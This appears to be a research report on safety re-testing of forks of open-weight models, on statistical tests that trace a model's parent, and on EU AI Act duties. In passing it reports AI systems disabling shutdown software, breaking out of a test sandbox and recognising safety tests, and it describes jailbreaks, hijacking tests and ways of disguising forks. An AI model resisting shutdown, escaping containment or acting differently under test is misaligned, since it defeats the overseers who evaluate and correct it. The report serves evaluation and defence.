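| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and an analysis that documents a margin of safety |

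Other Chinese developers had already begun to separate the decision to launch a model from the decision to publish its weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 while it tested and strengthened its controls, and gave selected security partners access first. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba introduced a new flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights.

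DeepSeek's policy should help the makers of forks because it calls for testing the parent in the form they receive. Future model cards must also state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it published the weights. But DeepSeek does not promise to publish the full analysis for its most capable models, and it relies on expert judgement, which is harder for outsiders to check than fixed limits. The lower levels also depend on competitors' models, so a DeepSeek model can drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any less dangerous if another developer releases a stronger one.

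The tests without filters leave the model's safety training in place, but a fork may lose it. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss by removing the refusals and then measuring what the model could do. To anticipate ordinary commercial forks, a developer could also fine-tune its model on a few typical business tasks before release, test the refusals again, and publish the results from before and after fine-tuning.

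### Whether the weights matter in a closed product

Customers of a closed fork never handle its weights, so it is debatable whether the behavior of the weights alone matters. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that "Safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model." He cited the permissions an agent receives and the sandboxes, or isolated environments, it runs in. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, also said much of the danger comes from the harness, since a model that can open files and run code can do far more than answer a dangerous question.

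This view fits closed forks well, because the maker can change the tools, filters and account rules much faster than it can retrain the weights. A programming agent that can't reach the internet can't send stolen data anywhere, even if its refusals have weakened. But the maker has to set up these controls itself. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and adversarial testing among the duties of whoever runs downloaded weights.

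The safety properties of the weights matter because product safeguards can fail too. In 2026, AISI found a general way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final configuration. If a company with OpenAI's resources has this difficulty, a smaller firm's first filter will probably miss many harmful requests, leaving only the model's own refusals to block them.

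Suppose a fork complies with 40 per cent of some class of harmful requests when tested without the product's filter, and the filter misses 10 per cent of the resulting answers. The product then delivers a harmful answer to 4 per cent of the requests. If the next round of training raises the fork's compliance rate to 80 per cent, the product's rate doubles to 8 per cent with the same filter. The real figure could be higher, because a request disguised well enough that the model answers it may also be hard for the filter to recognise.

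Some developers now build protection into the weights by limiting what the model can do. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent reduced the offensive cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A fork should keep these limits, as with the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, though heavy training on code may accidentally restore some of the missing ability. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, called the approach "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but not perfect. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also want developers to make the weights harder to misuse, but they concede that current techniques either weaken useful abilities or can be circumvented.

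Ghosh is right that the result for the whole product matters most to a customer, but that is no reason for the maker to leave the weights untested. An update can remove most of the model's refusals without changing the test results for the filtered product. The damage would then appear only when somebody got past the filter or the company loosened it.

### Forks in circulation

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many forks report safety tests. Such a survey would have to be large, since Laufer and colleagues' dataset covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Their family trees record parentage but not testing, and many public models do not even name a parent. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Hugging Face held thousands of versions whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, including hundreds made from gpt-oss. People who download a model labelled "uncensored"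 can tell that its safeguards were removed, but a fork that lost its refusals as a side effect of training on customer-service transcripts carries no such label.

The closest figure concerns developers' own releases. The Bulgarian news site Actualno, in *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that safety results had been published for 3.6 per cent (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. If large companies rarely publish such results, small makers of forks are unlikely to publish them more often, but that is a guess.

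A person could estimate the share of public forks that report safety tests, to within about five percentage points, by reading the model cards of a random sample of 400. For closed forks, there is no list to sample from, and the best available evidence is about demand for the parent models. According to a Mozilla report cited by Hall, seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight.

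### Designing the re-test

A re-test should show what the maker's changes did to the weights, what the filters contribute, and how the finished product behaves. Three sets of results on the same prompts are enough.

| Test run | What it adds | Who can usually run it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, without filters | The baseline | Anyone with the hardware |
| Fork, without filters | The effect of the maker's changes, by comparison with the parent | The maker, or an evaluator it admits |
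| Fork, with the product's filters | What customers get, and what the filters contribute | The maker or a customer |

Everything else should match the product: the chat template, system prompt, compression, tools and sampling settings. A single instruction can change the results considerably. When the Beijing group Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026, the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39 per cent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2 per cent when explicitly told to allow shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. If only one of the two models, parent or fork, has the product's system prompt, the comparison may mostly measure the prompt. Running the parent in its developer's recommended configuration as well can show whether the product's settings alone have weakened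 it.

A small audit of Kimi K3 by Anzen Research shows the problem with changing several things at once. Measures of misalignment and persuasion differed several-fold between two set-ups, and Anzen warns that some of its refusal figures reflect the hosting provider's filter. But the set-ups also differed in reasoning mode, so the audit doesn't show how much of the difference came from the filter.

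CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 is a useful example of how to set up a re-test. CAISI served the compressed version that Z.ai appears to offer customers, used the developer's recommended settings, and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores to check its installation. Mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a particular prompt from Z.ai. On ExploitBench, the browser-flaw benchmark, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent, while its joint report with AISI gives 24 per cent. A company should therefore re-test the parent itself instead of comparing its fork with a published figure.

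The harmful requests should include some with jailbreaks and some without, in every language the product supports, with enough in each category to reveal a failure limited to that category. GLM-5.2's results suggest writing some tasks in two versions that ask for the same work, one stating a malicious purpose and one giving no purpose. If a fork refuses only the first version, it has learned to recognise the wording.

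For a product like Composer 2, most of the test should consist of agent tasks. The evaluator lets the model use its tools in an isolated environment and records what it does, including how far it gets before it declines. Isolation needs care, since Kimi K3 broke out of one of AISI's test environments, according to Ding and Anderson. Hijacking tests put hostile instructions into emails, calendar entries or documents and check whether the agent obeys them. CAISI chose the most effective attack for each model on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another, so that a lucky choice of attack would not inflate the result. The maker of a fork should choose attacks for the fork separately, because the attack that worked best on the parent may not work best on the fork.

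The same runs should include harmless requests, such as a hospital pharmacist's question about lethal doses, to test for over-refusal. One judge, human or automated, should score both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, and a person should check a sample of the verdicts.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a company sends its fork 300 harmful requests and the fork fulfils none. The true rate need not be zero. If the fork fulfils a share *p* of such requests, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

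*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a fork gives no harmful answers to 300 test requests, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of harmful answers to such requests is below about 1 per cent. This bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of test requests. If customers sent 10,000 requests of this kind in a month, up to about 100 harmful answers would still be consistent with the test result. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 test requests without a harmful answer.

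The bounds are much weaker for small categories. If only 30 of the 300 requests concern fraud and there are no failures among them, the upper bound on the failure rate for fraud is about 9.5 per cent. The same formula applies to refusals. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit tasks, which is consistent with a true refusal rate of up to about 26 per cent on tasks of that kind.

In the second example, the company gives 500 harmful requests to both parent and fork. On 24 of them the fork fails and the parent refuses, and on 4 the parent fails and the fork refuses. On the other 472 the two agree. If the company's changes had made no difference, the 28 disagreements should divide about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split. With *b* failures by the fork alone and *c* by the parent alone, the statistic is

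χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (24 − 4)² / (24 + 4) ≈ 14.3

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5 per cent of the time, and one as high as 14.3 about twice in 10,000. The fork is almost certainly less safe than its parent on requests like these. The estimated rise is 4 percentage points ((24 − 4)/500), with a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 6 points.

The pairing matters because a fork usually changes some verdicts in each direction, as Kaya found even with mild compression. Twenty-eight changed verdicts would be weak evidence of a change in safety if they had split 15 to 13. The same calculation on the harmless requests shows whether over-refusal has changed.

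McNemar's statistic ignores the 472 requests on which the models agree, so it doesn't measure how safe either model is. If both failed on 10 of those requests, the failure rate rose from 2.8 per cent in the parent to 6.8 per cent in the fork. If both failed on 200, it rose from 40.8 to 44.8 per cent. The statistic is 14.3 in both cases, but in the second the company should look for another parent. For the exploit tasks, which GLM-5.2 never refused, *b* would be zero whatever the company did to the weights.

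### What the calculations leave out

Both calculations treat the test requests as a fair sample of the harmful requests the product will receive. But attackers choose requests they expect to succeed, and may try many times. If a model fulfils a request 1 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, it has about a 39 per cent chance of fulfilling it at least once in 50 attempts. *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that AISI found DeepSeek's refusals on cybersecurity could give way when testers simply repeated a request. The test requests may also be similar to one another. If the 300 are 30 requests, each worded ten ways, the bound could be closer to 9.5 per cent than to 1.

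The judge also makes mistakes. If it misses a fifth of harmful answers, the bound in the first example rises from about 1 to about 1.24 per cent. A failure also counts the same whether the answer is vague or gives complete instructions, although a fork with 24 new vague failures may be less worrying than one with five detailed ones. CAISI therefore scored the amount of relevant detail separately, and found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

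The numbers apply to one fork. Fraser and colleagues found that another training run on the same data could give a noticeably different rate, so the maker needs to repeat the test on every version it releases. Neither calculation covers backdoors.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers at Fudan University found that some leading Chinese and Western models could detect when they were being tested for safety, according to dnoticias.pt. Fangcun reported the same about DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and cautioned that its test results might not reflect normal use. Comparing a fork with its parent helps only if both recognise the test equally often, and training the fork on a company's real working sessions could well change how often it does. Test tasks built from the product's own logs, with the harmful element inserted into otherwise ordinary work, should be harder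 to recognise than a list of standard questions.

A customer can send the 300 requests through the product if the vendor permits it. The comparison of 500 pairs also requires the parent's weights, so if the vendor hasn't named the parent, the customer can't run the comparison until someone identifies the parent.

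## Tests that identify a model's parent

When a vendor doesn't name a fork's parent, clues sometimes turn up by accident, and several statistical tests can check a suspected parent. Tests that compare the models' weights make very few mistakes but require both models' files. Comparing the models' answers is less accurate, but it also works on a closed product.

### Accidental clues

People learned of Composer 2's parent from a model identifier, which is easy to change, and of Rakuten AI 3.0's parent from a configuration file, which describes only the architecture.

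The tokenizer is a slightly better clue. The parent's weights are tied to its vocabulary, so the maker of a fork usually keeps the tokenizer. But a developer can also use another company's tokenizer for a model it trains from scratch, and a whole family of models may share one tokenizer. In *TokenPrint* (2026), a test based only on tokenizer group and size picked the wrong parent for a 7-billion-weight model. The true parent was a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, which a comparison of the models' outputs ranked first.

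Asking the model who made it is even less reliable. The vendor can put an answer in the system prompt, and training data copied from another model may contain that model's name.

### Comparing weights

Earlier researchers found that measuring the size of the difference between two models' weights is an unreliable way to tell whether one is a fork of the other, because a fork can be further from its parent than two unrelated models are from each other. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found a way to give this distance a meaningful scale in *Independence Tests for Language Models*.

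One method relies on the arbitrary order of the units inside a layer. A layer has thousands of hidden units, each with its own row of weights, and shuffling them doesn't change the model's outputs if the next layer is adjusted to match. Further training changes the units' weights but doesn't reorder them, so unit 17 of a fork should still resemble unit 17 of its parent. In an unrelated model, unit 17 is no more likely than any other unit to resemble the parent's unit 17.

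The tester shuffles one model *T* times, measures how similar each shuffled copy is to the other model, and computes

*p* = (1 + number of copies at least as similar as the original) / (*T* + 1)

With 99 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. A faster version of the test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matched units are in the same order in both models.

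The *p*-value is exact if the random starting weights had no preferred order and the training method treated every unit alike. Common training algorithms such as Adam meet the second condition, but one that gave each unit a learning rate based on its position would not. Only one of the two models has to meet both conditions, so a developer that knows how it trained its own model can test another developer's model without trusting that developer's account of how it was trained.

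Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same Llama architecture. The faster test gave all 69 related pairs a *p*-value of about 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less, the limit of what the software could represent. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2.

Someone who wants to hide a fork can defeat this test by shuffling the units after training. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test for a common type of layer in which each unit has two rows of weights that must be moved together. The test matches the two models' units using the outputs of one row, matches them again using the other, and checks whether the matches agree. It doesn't give exact *p*-values, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs of models were spread out much as true *p*-values would be. It works across different architectures and can trace individual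 layers. For example, it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B were used in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the tables of numbers that two models store for their tokens. They calculate the rotation that best turns one table into the other. For a fork and its parent, this rotation is close to no rotation at all, while for unrelated models it is essentially random. If the tables have *d* columns and *t* is the sum of the rotation's diagonal entries after the best reordering of the columns, then

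*p* ≈ *d*! × exp(−*t*²/2)

For *d* = 4,096, *t* can be as high as 4,096. The estimate falls below 1 once *t* exceeds about 245 and is around 10⁻⁶⁵⁰⁰ at *t* = 300. The method needs only the tokens that both vocabularies contain, so it still works if the tokenizer has been changed. It assumes that training treats all rotations alike, which is only approximately true of Adam, but Zhang and Goldstein report that it still works after trillions of tokens of further training. It classified every pair correctly on LeaFBench, a public benchmark on which four earlier methods scored between 81.2 and 99.6 per cent.

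A positive result from any of these tests means that two models' weights share an origin. It doesn't show which model came first, or whether both are forks of a third. Release dates often settle the order, but if a company's model has two plausible parents from the same family, identifying the right one may require other evidence.

Other methods compare the internal activity of two models as they process the same text. *AttnDiff* (2026), for example, changes one word so that a sentence contradicts itself, then measures how each model's attention (the weight it gives to each earlier token) shifts. The choice of text can distort such comparisons. *SELF* (2025) reports that REEF, an earlier method of this kind, produced severe false positives on some data sets. It also found that an accuser could choose input tokens that made two independent models look similar under HuRef, a mostly weight-based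 method. An accusation is therefore more credible if the accuser did not choose the inputs.

### Comparing answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for customers who can only send prompts to a product. It checks whether the suspected fork's outputs match those of a candidate parent more often than they match those of unrelated models.

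1. The tester draws a set of short random prompts, leaving out any with an obvious next word, such as "To be or not to".
2. The tester records each model's most likely next token and computes the share of prompts on which the suspected fork and the candidate parent agree.
3. The tester does the same for several control models, which resemble the candidate in purpose and ability but are certainly not ancestors of the suspected fork.
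4. For each control, a *z*-test gives the probability of seeing such a large lead for the candidate by chance.
5. The tester sorts the *m* resulting *p*-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on up to 0.05. This is the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which keeps the overall risk of a chance finding at 5 per cent. The test names the candidate as the parent only if every *p*-value is below its threshold.

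Suppose the suspected fork agrees with the candidate on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the best of ten controls on 540. The average agreement is 0.58, so

*z* = (0.62 − 0.54) / √(0.58 × 0.42 × 2/1,000) ≈ 3.6

The *p*-value is about 0.00015, below the strictest threshold of 0.005. The other nine controls agree with the suspected fork less often, so their *p*-values are no higher, and the test identifies the candidate as the parent.

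With the same percentages but only 200 prompts, *z* would be 1.6 and the test would be inconclusive. With 10,000 prompts, a lead of 62 to 60 per cent would give a *z* of 2.9, enough to identify a parent from a two-point difference that similar training data could easily produce. More prompts therefore help the test find true parents, but they also increase the number of false identifications. The results of Nikolić and colleagues show both effects. In the table, precision is the share of identified parents that were correct, and recall is the share of true parent–fork pairs that the test found, both in per cent.

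| Prompts | Precision, models of 1 to 4 billion weights | Recall | Precision, models under 1 billion weights | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 81 | 95 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 86 | 94 | 68 |
| 2,000 | 98 | 89 | 92 | 77 |

Nikolić and colleagues report an overall precision of 90 to 95 per cent and recall of 80 to 90 per cent with 3,000 prompts. The *z*-test treats the two agreement rates as independent, but both come from the same prompts, so a paired test such as McNemar's would suit the data better.

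Precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, it fell to 55 per cent for the larger models and below 10 per cent for the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and coding models. Two unrelated coding models often agree because both write code, so a tester who suspects that Composer 2 comes from Kimi K2.5 would need other strong coding models as controls.

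### Stemma and its decision regions

The first token of an answer also depends on the chat template and the system prompt, which a customer usually can't see. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) re-tested the method of Nikolić and colleagues with each model in its usual prompt format. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair of related models scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.988 when every model received plain text, but 0.556 when the formats differed.

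Their own method, Stemma, uses multiple-choice questions, so the wording of an answer doesn't matter. All the questions for which a model picks a given option form one of its decision regions. In symbols, if *h*(*q*) is the model's choice on question *q*, the region for option *d* is

*R*_*d* = {*q* : *h*(*q*) = *d*}

A fork should inherit much of its parent's pattern of answers. Stemma selects 40 questions that reveal this inheritance from 3,000 in a public knowledge test. It keeps questions on which the parent picks the same wrong answer when the options are reordered and scores that answer well above the others. It also favours wrong answers that an unrelated model rarely gives. Scholars trace the ancestry of manuscripts in a similar way, since two copyists who share an unusual mistake probably worked from the same source.

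The tester then asks the suspected fork each of the 40 questions four times, with the options in a different order each time, and counts how many of the 160 answers match the parent's. With Qwen2.5-7B as the parent, an instruction-tuned fork matched it on 39 of the 40 questions, and the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B matched it on 10. With 40 random questions, the counts were 32 and 21, so carefully chosen questions distinguish the two models much more clearly.

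On 770 pairs drawn from 56 published models, Stemma reached an AUC of 0.967. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, it detected 87.8 per cent of related ones. Changes to system prompts, sampling settings and retrieved documents had little effect on detection. On a separate set of 1,260 pairs that included such changes, Stemma detected 93.5 per cent of related pairs.

A false-positive rate of 1 per cent is low when testing one suspected parent, but a customer who compared a product with 200 possible parents would expect about two false matches. The test would have an 88 per cent chance of identifying the true parent if it was among the 200. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a Stemma score as the sole basis for an accusation. They tested models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, far smaller than the parents of leading commercial products.

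### Fingerprints planted by the parent's developer

The parent's developer can make the model easier to identify later by training it, before release, to give secret replies to secret questions. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes one scheme in which the model learns 1,024 such pairs. For example, it answers "Deutsch" when asked for the official language of Germany, which is a natural answer but an unusual one in English. The developer can later ask a suspected fork the same questions. This kind of fingerprint is a harmless backdoor, and the maker of a fork can weaken it by further training, just as it can weaken a harmful one.

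*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) found that ten questions can be enough for a good balance between missed forks and false matches, even after fine-tuning. Suppose an unrelated model gives each secret reply 10 per cent of the time, while a fork still gives it 70 per cent. If the developer asks ten questions and requires at least five secret replies, it will flag the unrelated model about 0.16 per cent of the time and the fork about 95 per cent.

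A vendor that discovers a fingerprint's questions can block them or train away the fixed replies. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* therefore proposes using a statistical bias instead. The developer trains the model to favour certain words slightly when it writes a chosen kind of text, such as French, and later looks for that bias across 1,000 answers.

Planted fingerprints mainly help the developer that planted them. A customer can't use one unless the developer shares the secret, and nobody can add one to copies of a model that are already in circulation.

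### A suspected fork in a closed product

The American company Writer sells a closed model called Palmyra X5 and has not named a parent for it. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, repeatedly asked 165 hosted models, in four languages, for one-word answers such as a random number from 1 to 100 or a favourite colour. Models answer such questions consistently, even when asked to choose at random. Palmyra X5's answers differed from those of the open-weight Qwen3 235B no more than two halves of a single model's answers typically differ from each other. *Forty Questions* (2026) later used a different set of questions and found that the two models were each other's nearest neighbours.

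These studies provide much better evidence of descent than a label does, but neither proves it. Bruckner's method is good at checking whether two services run the same model. When its threshold is set so that false matches and missed matches are equally common, each error rate is 7.3 per cent. The method is weaker at identifying ancestry, assigning only 59.5 per cent of models to the correct family, compared with 18.4 per cent by chance. Hidden instructions may also be shaping Palmyra X5's answers, because Writer bills customers for 243 input tokens when they ask it a one-line question, according to *Forty Questions*.

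Writer has named GLM-5.2 as the parent of Palmyra X5's successor. Zhu and colleagues compared the weights of an earlier Palmyra model for finance with those of Llama 2 and found the two models independent. Different versions of one product can evidently have different ancestry, so an evaluator has to test each version separately.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model, on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), claiming that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The paper argues that Huawei used upcycling, which turns an ordinary model into a larger mixture-of-experts model by reusing its weights and then training further.

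One test compares how widely the attention weights are spread in each layer of two models. Each layer has four attention matrices, and the test computes the standard deviation of the weights in each. This gives four curves per model, each tracking one type of matrix from the first layer to the last. The test then rescales the curves and computes the correlation between the two models' versions of each one. For Pangu and Qwen, the correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, with an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most other pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

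Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged using other developers' open-source code. That would explain a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code, which zhangxinyue (2025) reports the accusers also cited. The notice shows where the code came from but is not evidence about the weights. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survives, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*.

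Zhang and Goldstein classify the statistic as a similarity score that needs a calibrated threshold, because it doesn't give the probability that two independently trained models would be this similar. Yoon and colleagues did calculate *p*-values for their correlations, but an ordinary correlation test treats the layers as independent observations, and neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other. If the spread of the weights rises with depth in two unrelated models, their curves will correlate strongly. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues describe as natural variation among models that share training infrastructure and methods. The top of that range is close to the figure in dispute, so a similar training recipe might be enough to produce a high correlation.

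Still, the statistic is better than these objections suggest. Zhang and Goldstein tested it against their own method and found it correct on 99.6 per cent of the LeaFBench pairs. Yoon and colleagues also found closely matching curves in an acknowledged case of upcycling, where Alibaba made a mixture-of-experts model from the smaller Qwen-1.8B. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also matched in their feed-forward layers, where two Qwen models differed substantially.

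The correlation justified a closer investigation but didn't prove copying. The two models have different architectures and tokenizers, but the second test from Zhu and colleagues works across architectures, and the rotation test works across tokenizers. Both sets of weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power could run these tests and get a firmer answer than the original accusation provided.

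### What weakens the tests

Heavy further training affects tests that compare models' answers much more than tests that compare their weights. Llemma, a mathematics model that started from Llama 2, was trained on another 750 billion tokens, over a third of the amount used for Llama 2 itself, and the weight tests still detected the relationship easily. But when Zhu and colleagues compared next-token predictions, those of CodeLlama, another fork of Llama 2, were less similar to Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models were. After further training as heavy as Composer 2's, a test that compares answers could well miss the parent.

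Similar training data can lead unrelated models to give similar answers, but it doesn't seem to affect tests that compare weights. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights and found no sign of a relationship at any of four stages of training.

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's outputs without copying the teacher's weights, so a weight test treats the two as independent. A test of answers may detect the teacher's influence and wrongly report it as descent. *TokenPrint* examined five models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. The documented parent ranked first in one case and second in the other four. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-based student, the closest match was another of R1's students, which had a different parent.

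A test may identify one parent of a merged model and miss the others. Several forks of the same parent may also look almost equally close to the merged model. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) lists merging and accidental matches in large collections of models among the problems that need further study. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) describes telling models of the same family apart as an important remaining challenge for tests based on models' answers.

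A vendor may also deliberately disguise a fork. Stemma and the work by Nikolić and colleagues both assume that the vendor isn't trying to evade detection. Stemma's questions come from a public collection, so a vendor could train its fork to answer them differently. Bruckner's everyday questions are harder to recognise, because a tester can keep rewording them. Disguising the weights takes more effort. The second test from Zhu and colleagues withstands shuffling and the retraining of individual layers from scratch, but nobody can list every possible disguise, so others might defeat it.

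A vendor that wants to prove its model's origin could let an independent auditor run the weight tests on the vendor's premises. The auditor would need only the weights of the vendor's model and of the suspected parents, and could publish the result without revealing the vendor's weights or training data.

### What a positive result is worth for safety

If a test shows that a closed product comes from DeepSeek-R1, an evaluator knows to try the jailbreak that CAISI found so effective against a later version of R1, to plant hostile instructions in the material an agent reads, and to check whether the product writes less secure code when a prompt mentions Tibet. An evaluator who didn't know the parent might never think of the Tibet test. Nikolić and colleagues also suggest that when somebody finds a fault in a parent, a company can search its own systems for forks that may share it.

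An ancestry test's result doesn't show whether the product has any of these faults. A weight test would almost certainly link Perplexity's R1 1776 and Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 to their parent, R1, even though their makers trained them specifically to change what R1 refuses. Researchers design ancestry tests to survive that kind of training. Bruckner left refusals out of his fingerprint so that changes in safety measures wouldn't affect it. Yoon and colleagues found that the curves of a Llama model stayed virtually identical after Nvidia had given it extensive instruction tuning and safety training, so removing safety training may also change the curves very little.

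Even if HonestAGI was right that Pangu derives from the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, that would be very weak evidence about Pangu's refusals. The base version had little safety training to pass on, and Huawei reports training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens. Safety tests are still worth running after a negative result, because a student model can acquire its teacher's unwanted traits even when weight tests correctly identify the two models as independent.

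## Records, licences and legal duties

Customers would need ancestry tests less if vendors had to name a fork's parent and publish the fork's test results. The European Union requires some makers of forks to do parts of this, depending mainly on how much compute they used.

### When the maker of a fork becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. The act doesn't specify when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider too. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the act's term for large-scale harm that the most advanced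 models could cause). The indicative criterion is

training compute of the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the parent

The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of data. A fork the same size as its parent therefore meets the criterion if its maker trained it on more than about a third as much data as the parent's developer used. The Commission expects few modifications to reach that level at present.

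If a company can't find out or estimate how much compute its parent's training used, it substitutes a fixed figure of 10²⁵ operations if the parent is a model with systemic risk, or 10²³ if it isn't. A third of the lower figure is about 3.3 × 10²², which is far below a third of the compute used to train any leading open-weight model. A company that wants to stay under the threshold has a good reason to find out how much compute its parent's training used.

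Composer 2 clears the threshold. Cursor says its additional training used about three times the parent's training compute, which is about nine times what the criterion requires. The Commission may count less than Cursor did, because for a parent without systemic risk it includes only computation that contributes directly to updating the weights. That may exclude the computation used to generate practice answers in reinforcement learning. But Composer 2 would fall below the threshold only if the Commission excluded more than about eight ninths of Cursor's figure.

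Ordinary commercial forks fall far below the threshold. Fine-tuning Kimi K2.5 on 100 million tokens would take about a hundred-thousandth of the threshold compute, and merging or quantizing it would take even less. Yet some of the 4-bit conversions that Kadadekar tested lowered refusal rates by more than 50 points. The European Commission could in principle still treat the maker of such a fork as a provider, because the test is whether the change is significant and the one-third figure is only indicative. But the Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that reads this will reasonably conclude that a small fine-tuning run creates no new duties as a model provider.

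If the parent's developer has clearly excluded the European market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there also counts as the model's provider, however little it changed the model.

### A rough compute estimate for Composer 2

The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. When a company starts from existing weights, the European Commission adds the compute used to train them to the company's own, so a fork can exceed the threshold even if its parent did not.

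Composer 2 may be an example. The usual approximation for training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. For Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model, the estimate takes *P* as the 32 billion weights in use at a time. Moonshot reports that it trained the base model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens and continued with about 15 trillion more for K2.5. The parent's compute is then roughly 6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 30.5 × 10¹² ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The other figures in the table follow from Cursor's statements about its share of the total.

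| Quantity | Rough estimate (operations) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
| One third of Kimi K2.5 (threshold for becoming a provider) | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Cursor's own training for Composer 2 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2 in total | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2.5 in total | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |

On these figures, Kimi K2.5 is below 10²⁵ and both of Cursor's models are above it. The estimate leaves out Moonshot's reinforcement learning and the processing of images, and it assumes Cursor's statements are accurate. If Cursor's ratio is right, Composer 2 still exceeds 10²⁵ as long as the parent was trained on more than about 13 trillion tokens. With the parent's compute as estimated, Composer 2 exceeds the threshold even if only a quarter of Cursor's own compute counts. Compute used to generate private training data counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold, because the definition used for that threshold is broader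 than the one for ordinary models.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has met, or will meet, the threshold. A provider whose model meets the threshold must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

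A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, but not by pointing to its safeguards. Cursor could also argue that Composer 2 isn't a general-purpose model, since a model that competently performs only a narrow set of tasks is exempt. Sanger's remark that it would not help with taxes or poems would then become a legal claim that somebody could check. But the guidelines treat code as text, and the parent is clearly general-purpose. The estimate can't show how the Commission would classify Composer 2 or whether Cursor has already notified the Commission.

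### Who learns the parent's name

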